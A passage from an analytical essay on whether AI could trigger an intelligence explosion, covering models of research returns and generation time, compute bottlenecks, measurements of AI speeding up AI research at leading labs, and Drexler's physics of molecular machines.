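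The floor removes the singularity completely, although it changes nothing about how much each round of research achieves.

### Ord's theorem

Ord turned this observation into a general result. Differential equations such as the standard one treat feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement in AI immediately speeds up the search for the next, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to it, so the volume rises in steps. An AI system has to be designed and trained before it can help develop its successor, so the generation time may be months.

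If the generation time never changes, no amount of improvement per generation can produce a singularity. Suppose each generation adds A² to A, which would make A infinite in finite time in the continuous model. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

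So a singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem is that one occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every level, however high. Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about endless steps.

A singularity requires both conditions, and the first can fail even if the rounds' durations fall toward zero. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, the total is about 100 years, and a singularity follows even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

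Ord points out that doubling time, the more familiar measure, hides the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If each round achieves more than the last, the doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays at, say, six months. An observer who saw the doubling time shrink might expect a singularity, but none can occur while the generation time stays fixed.

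Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity therefore becomes the default. In continuous models it occurs only in a narrow range of cases, such as dA/dt = kA × log(A), which might apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. In models that include generation time, it occurs whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to A and the generation time has a minimum. Rising growth rates are thus weak evidence of a singularity. If A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, it would never reach a singularity.

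The mathematics is sound, but the practical conclusion depends on whether generation times have a minimum above zero. Ord thinks they almost certainly do. An AI system might take only seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but that software accounts for a small part of its research ability, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. AI may greatly shorten both processes without bringing either close to zero.

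The theorem doesn't specify the minimum time. A minimum of either one year or one day would rule out a singularity, but people would have far less time to react if it were one day.

Ord also expects ceilings on A itself. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall well short of what physics allows. Training data may be missing for some skills, and an explosion may stall early because of faults in the AI that started it. Given all these limits, he finds it quite plausible that progress would start at its human pace, then grow faster than exponentially for a while as AI shortens the generation time. It would then settle into a rapid exponential at machine speed and finally level off.

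### What A measures

These models treat A as a number, and Ord argues that nobody knows what that number should measure. In the derivation from Jones's equation, A is efficiency. A rise in A means more copies of the same researcher, so the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. Ord treats this model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also make their successors cleverer.

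Intelligence is harder to measure on a scale. Researchers disagree about whether it means performing well at many tasks or learning new ones efficiently. Even if they could rank every AI system, they would still need to decide how far apart the ranks are. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning, and measured by those odds the same programs have improved exponentially.

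The choice of scale can therefore affect whether growth counts as faster than exponential. It usually doesn't affect whether growth reaches a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. The exception is a scale that can reach infinity when nothing dramatic has happened. If a machine makes mistakes ever more rarely and finally stops making them, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. Ord gives the same warning about "time horizons", a widely quoted measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

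### Estimates of the returns to research

The returns ratio λ/β is estimated from historical data. It is above 1 if software efficiency in a field has doubled more times than research effort has. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the main estimates, which come from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

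| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | several fields of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

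Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If the equation held for ever, all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit into the following two months, which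 is a good reason to think that it would fail before then.

The worked example that blew up, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, has almost the same ratio of λ to β. But its λ exceeds its β by only 0.2, compared with 0.39 for Chan and colleagues. Starting from the same 4.5 months, it would need about 31 months for the tenfold speed-up. Their λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas researchers are usually assumed to partly duplicate one another's work.

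Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true ratio could be lower or higher. Compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the added compute, in which case the ratio would be lower with compute fixed. The ratio could also be higher, because most of the estimates include only the first and largest stage of training and leave out later improvements. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which could make the estimates too high or too low. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold for growth a hundred times faster.

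### Would compute hold it back?

AI research requires testing ideas by training models, which uses compute, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is limited to existing chips. If a million AIs doing research share the compute that a few thousand people now use for experiments, most of them may be waiting to run theirs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however much thinking is available, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. They consider that fairly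 implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute and thinking replace each other easily. But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be of little use for understanding the much larger models of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute in "near-frontier experiments", meaning tests at about the scale of the largest models of the time. The cost of one such test had risen faster than wages, and this measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this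 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra thinking cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

The two results point to opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too limited to choose between them. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time.

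Tadepalli cites a study that bears on which way of counting is right. It retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations made training about 6,900 times more efficient. Changes that help mainly at large scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, and the rest for a factor of only 2.6. If past progress depended this heavily on growing computing power, software researchers with a fixed stock of chips may find much less to discover.

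On the other hand, researchers already predict how large models will behave by extrapolating from small ones. If they can do this accurately from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, which may be possible but is so far only a hope.

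Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks again in a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Before AI can do the whole job

The standard derivation starts when AI systems can do everything an AI researcher does. Two recent models start earlier, when AI can do only part of the work.

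Tadepalli objects to treating researchers as interchangeable units. If they were, enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

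Tadepalli measured capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs humans. This gives a returns ratio of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws.

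Tadepalli says that this figure is not a 49 per cent chance of an explosion. It depends on ranges that he chose to span the published evidence, and his model leaves out compute for experiments. The more useful finding is how much the result depends on the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, for which estimates run from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

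Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They split it into three links: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the links, and progress accelerates without outside help if that product is above 1.

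Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using companies' reports of their engineers' productivity, they estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since AI systems began writing code on their own, which is about 60 per cent of the threshold. They call the calculation very rough and find that the gain per point has been rising.

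Crossing the threshold might accelerate progress only briefly. If AI systems greatly speed up one part of training but can't help with another, the second part will eventually take up nearly all the time, and further gains in the first will hardly matter. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

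Slower feedback loops could add to the fast software loop. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which train better AI. Using a method from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of such loops add up, so growth could accelerate even if no single loop were strong enough alone. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues expect abundant machine intelligence to speed up invention and production well beyond the AI industry. But chip factories take years to build, so each round of these loops takes much longer than a round of software improvement.

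### Yudkowsky and the case for diminishing returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky put the same question in terms of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006 the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it and shut it down after 28 minutes. It was slow because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and without those k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return was the same in both cases, but the generation time was different. This is close to the point that Ord made 13 years later.

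Yudkowsky set out the case against an intelligence explosion before arguing for one. On most interesting problems in computer science, equal improvements in performance require exponentially more computing. An AI system that worked on improving itself would therefore gain only the logarithm of the effort it invested, and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. Its progress would soon stop, in what he called an "intelligence fizzle". A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and companies might find it cheaper to employ people than to use AI.

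He replied with an argument from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these inventions to enlarge their own brains. An AI system could use its inventions to increase its own intelligence, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

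The second half of this reply is stronger than the first. It describes the same feedback that changes Jones's equation from one in which growth fades to one in which growth can accelerate. Yudkowsky called the first half, which concerns evolution, "incredibly oversimplified". It measures how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers improving software may face a quite different curve.

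The argument from diminishing returns has better data behind it. In fields from farming to semiconductors, keeping up a steady rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. But this alone doesn't show that AI progress must die out, because the models already include diminishing returns, through β. AI progress can accelerate anyway if the AI research workforce grows fast enough. The argument from logarithms also depends on the scale, as Elo ratings do. A gain that looks like one more equal step on a test could let an AI system do a researcher's job. Critics would need to show that such gains add too little research to produce the next round of gains, and the estimates of λ/β are attempts to test this.

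Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives a different reason for doubt in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He models discovery as choosing which idea to test next. Each test takes the same time whoever chooses it, so intelligence helps only by avoiding bad ideas. If a person spots the best available idea one time in ten and otherwise picks at random, a perfect chooser can be at most ten times faster. In his simulations, the advantage always stayed below such limits.

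The limit follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, under which even a perfect chooser cannot invent a quicker test or think of an idea that was not on the list. Still, the fixed time for each test is a real constraint, with the same effect as a minimum generation time. Luuk accepts that this constraint is much weaker where tests are purely digital. AI research is mostly digital, but training a leading model can still take three months or more.

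### A large gain without a singularity

The first assumption is only that AI research by AI systems accelerates sharply. It does not require a singularity, or even growth that keeps accelerating forever. Ord points out that if AI merely did the research humans would have done, but ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

The worked example with β at 0.9 can do something similar, although its growth always slows down. Suppose AI systems suddenly make the research workforce ten times larger. With λ at 0.7, progress becomes about five times faster, and A reaches 32 times its starting level in one year instead of five. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute alone could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's systems do. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.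 If experiments did not slow such a large workforce down, the first burst of progress could be very large even with diminishing returns.

On this evidence, a sharp acceleration is plausible but far from certain. Estimates of the returns to research are close enough to the threshold that better data could put them on either side. A shortage of compute for experiments is the most likely obstacle, but researchers do not yet know whether it would stop an acceleration or only slow it. A singularity is less likely than the continuous equations suggest, because each generation probably takes some minimum time. Even so, the difference between a singularity and a 30-fold improvement in a year would matter little to people living through either.

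The models do not show that an intelligence explosion would lead to molecular nanotechnology. The variable A stands for progress in AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues warn could outpace progress in broader abilities. An AI system can quickly check whether a change to its own training code worked, but experiments in chemistry and biology give slower and less reliable results. A system might therefore become thousands of times more efficient at improving itself without getting much better at designing a molecular machine.

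## Measurements of AI doing AI research

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of the work at the companies that build them, and those companies had begun to publish figures on it. Most of the figures count tasks that AI completes. Assumption 1 is about how fast AI improves, and there is much less direct data on that.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Researchers at OpenAI hand much of their work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79 per cent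 for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The hours are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes how the company produced similar figures. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures rest on the same method, "completed" means that one AI system judged another to have done what the researcher asked without anyone stepping in.

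This method could overstate the agents' abilities, because the judge may accept work that a careful colleague would reject, and the uncertain cases may include many failures. It could also understate their improvement, because researchers gave them longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. The 46 per cent figure does not measure the share of AI research that AI can do, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

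Agents still often need human help on longer tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Other OpenAI figures measure how much AI its researchers use. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 by the time of the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. But an agent that spends all night on a bad idea raises these totals as much as one that finds a better way to train models. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, but OpenAI had more chips too, so the agents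 cannot explain the whole increase.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding its office hours. This evidence is more modest than other measurements, but harder to explain away.

### Long tasks and open-ended ones

METR sets tasks for AI systems and estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

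A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, and the agent may finish it in minutes. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be.

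The time horizons of AI models have grown exponentially. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks and lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The tasks then became too easy for the best models, and by May METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

The newest edition, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. ("R&D" is research and development.) Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the researchers tried to deal with that problem by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but did worse on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable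 Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A plausible reason for this unevenness is that companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a computer can check the answer immediately. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. AI research includes both kinds of work, so a model could become excellent at the checkable part while people still have to do the rest.

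### Trials that compare people with and without AI

Allowing AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbidding it on others is the cleanest way to measure whether it speeds up a programmer. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

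The tools in that trial date from early 2025 and are long obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because companies often estimate the benefit of AI by asking their staff.

When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

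Even a perfect trial of open-source programmers would leave out most of what AI researchers do. Benchmarks of AI research test that work more directly, but METR (2026) noted in July that most have no human score for comparison, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent may also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

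### Faster tasks, slower progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of that work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80 days' work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup could be at most fivefold. A larger speedup would require AI to accelerate the other 20 days' work too.

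The same reasoning applies to counts of code. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a figure for its code output in the second quarter of 2026, and METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what it implied for research. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and the other half can't be sped up, faster coding can at most double the engineer's code output. A bigger rise would suggest that AI is helping with the other half too, or that much of the new code is of little use. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. One reply to his post pointed out that faster coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Code output could then rise sharply while progress stayed much the same.

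AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, for two reasons that Ajeya Cotra of METR gives in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). First, experiments take compute as well as labour. In a simple economic formula where the two matter equally, the pace of software improvement rises only with the square root of the speed-up in labour. AI that makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster would speed up researchers 3.6-fold, and software would then improve 1.9 times as fast. Second, AI also improves through larger training runs, which faster researchers don't necessarily speed up. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. By that estimate, software that improves 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress between 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast.

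OpenAI's September report contains a small sign that a shortage of compute holds researchers back. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity almost at once, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

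### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The article also reports that DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate and that the new model scored above the trend. The company attributed the higher score to more compute and investment in its organisation.

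But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements can be true. As new ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep up its pace. If AI supplies the extra effort, it may account for much of the year's gain even though the rate of progress has not changed. More frequent releases are also compatible with a steady rate if each release is a smaller step. The interview may also reflect work done after the data in the October report were collected.

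Kavukcuoglu's statement would conflict with the report if it meant that AI had produced the above-trend score, which the report attributes to other causes. The report deserves more weight on speed because it refers to a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's phrase "a major factor" is vague.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work there by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic's only payment to METR was free use of its models for the work.

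METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used in their model of self-improvement. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's version since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Comparison | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
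| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution.

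Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards the same figure. In autumn 2026, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5, and later about 1.7 times in the one for its smaller Haiku model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; "RSI" means recursive self-improvement). Staff informally estimated that the effect on their own work was about twelvefold.

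A twelvefold gain for researchers may be compatible with only a twofold gain in progress. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling overall progress requires researchers to work roughly four to nine times faster, and perhaps ten times faster by now, because they have already used up the easier ideas. But for a tenfold speed-up, no more than a tenth of the original work could still go at its old speed, even if AI did the rest instantly. OpenAI's agents fail to finish more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and people do nearly all the planning. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI in automating this work. If not, either labour matters more than Cotra's formula assumes, or some of the doubling has another cause.

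Surveys of staff cannot settle this. When Anthropic used one in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that accurate answers are known to be hard to get. A faster-rising score also does not show by itself that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People can invent such a method without help from AI.

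The public also cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted. The index depends partly on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise no change of pace.

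Companies choose what to count and when to publish it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to show accelerating progress, since that appeals to investors. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to show instead that people are still in charge. METR's access makes Anthropic's figures more credible than if the company had reported them alone, but METR still relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

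### What would mark the start of an explosion

Together, the measurements make it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research at at least one leading company, which is the start of what assumption 1 requires. A speed-up of about two times would be large in any other industry, but DeepMind's data show no speed-up, and the estimate for Anthropic falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

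Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

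Crossing such a line would not by itself be an intelligence explosion, because in an explosion the pace of progress would keep rising. If the pace doubled and stayed there, each year would bring two years of improvement at the earlier pace. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's main estimate compares the pace in only two periods, which is too few to show whether a doubled pace will rise to four times the original or fall back towards it.

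The clearest sign would be a series of such estimates that kept rising, say from two to three to five times the old rate, while the supply of chips grew no faster than before. The generation time, meaning the time between models that are clearly better than their predecessors, should also shrink. Frequent small releases would not be evidence of this. OpenAI's records should show agents taking over the planning and interventions becoming rare, even on tasks that last weeks. METR's staff should start to find AI-designed tests useful. Acceleration at several companies, measured by tests that none of them had chosen, would be much stronger evidence than a rise in one company's index.

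If agents kept finishing more tasks while the capability indexes rose no faster, as at DeepMind, that would count against an explosion. It would suggest that the remaining human work or the supply of chips was limiting progress. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, and this pattern would fit their view.

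Outsiders might see any of these signs late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. A real acceleration would show first in private data like the data Anthropic redacted. OpenAI has said the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

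## What physics allows molecular machines to do

An AI system that excels at research still needs a way to turn its designs into hardware, so the scenario's second assumption is that general molecular manufacturing is physically possible. Most of the technical case for this comes from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Drexler had already described molecular machines in words in *Engines of Creation*, and in *Nanosystems* he calculated how far they would bend, how much heat they would give off and how often they would fail.

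Drexler wanted a lower bound on what such machines could do, so he chose parts simple enough to analyse and left wide safety margins. He would rather reject a design that works than accept one that doesn't. He left out nanometre-scale electronics, for instance, because quantum effects make them hard to model. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, or about six carbon–carbon bonds laid end to end.)

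### Small, stiff and dry

Suppose an engineer shrinks a machine to half its size in every direction and keeps its parts moving at the same speed in metres per second. Each part has half as far to travel, so the machine completes twice as many cycles per second. If it handles the same fraction of its own mass in each cycle, it processes its own mass in half the time.

Most of Drexler's startling figures come from this scaling law. *Engines of Creation*, as quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compares an assembler arm with a human arm, which is fifty million times longer. The assembler arm could swing fifty million times as often, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. The arm that Drexler sketched in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. If it placed one atom per movement, a million times a second, it would handle its own mass in about four seconds.

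Shrinking a machine also causes problems with heat and wear. Each time the machine's size halves, its power and waste heat per cubic metre both double. A thinner bearing also wears out sooner because it has less material to lose. Drexler argued that a perfectly smooth bearing would not wear away gradually, because strong bonds would hold every atom in place until something broke a bond. He planned for spare parts to take over when that happened.

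He chose diamondoid for its stiffness, since diamond resists stretching about five times as well as steel. He put the machinery in a vacuum because the tools for mechanosynthesis have to be highly reactive, and in air or water they would react with the first stray molecule that reached them.

### How far heat shakes a tool

At room temperature every object vibrates, and a molecular tool might shake too much to hit its target. A standard result of physics gives the typical size of the shaking:

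x = √(k_B × T / s)

Here x is the tip's typical (root-mean-square) distance from its resting place along one direction, T is the temperature, s is the arm's stiffness (the force needed per metre of deflection), and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, k_B × T is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. Dividing this by a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and taking the square root gives 2.0 × 10^−11 metres, or 0.02 nanometres. A carbon–carbon bond in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the tip jitters by about an eighth of a bond length.

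The displacement follows a bell curve. At any given moment, the chance that the tip is a whole bond length off along that direction is about 4 in 100 trillion, but the chance that it is half a bond length off is about 1 in 6,500. Drexler aimed for about one error in a trillion operations, so whether an arm this stiff is good enough depends on how close the nearest wrong reaction site is.

A solid diamond beam 100 nanometres long has to be about 14 nanometres thick to have a bending stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which is why Drexler's arm is short and thick. Solid protein is roughly 300 times less stiff than diamond. A protein beam of the same shape would jitter by about 0.35 nanometres, more than two bond lengths, so it could not pick out one atom on a surface by position alone. Halving every dimension of an arm halves its stiffness and increases its jitter by 41 per cent, so designers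 can't keep shrinking the arm to make it faster.

The calculation shows only that heat does not prevent a stiff arm from putting a molecule in the right place at room temperature. It does not cover what happens once the molecule is there, when the tool might fail to release it or nearby atoms might rearrange themselves. It also assumes that only the arm flexes. If the tool at its end or the surface it presses on is as flexible as the arm, the jitter is larger.

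### From molecules to a kilogram

An arm that places a million carbon atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram. A factory would need around 14 million billion such arms to do it in an hour. Together they would weigh only about a gram, so the number of arms is not the difficulty if the arms work.

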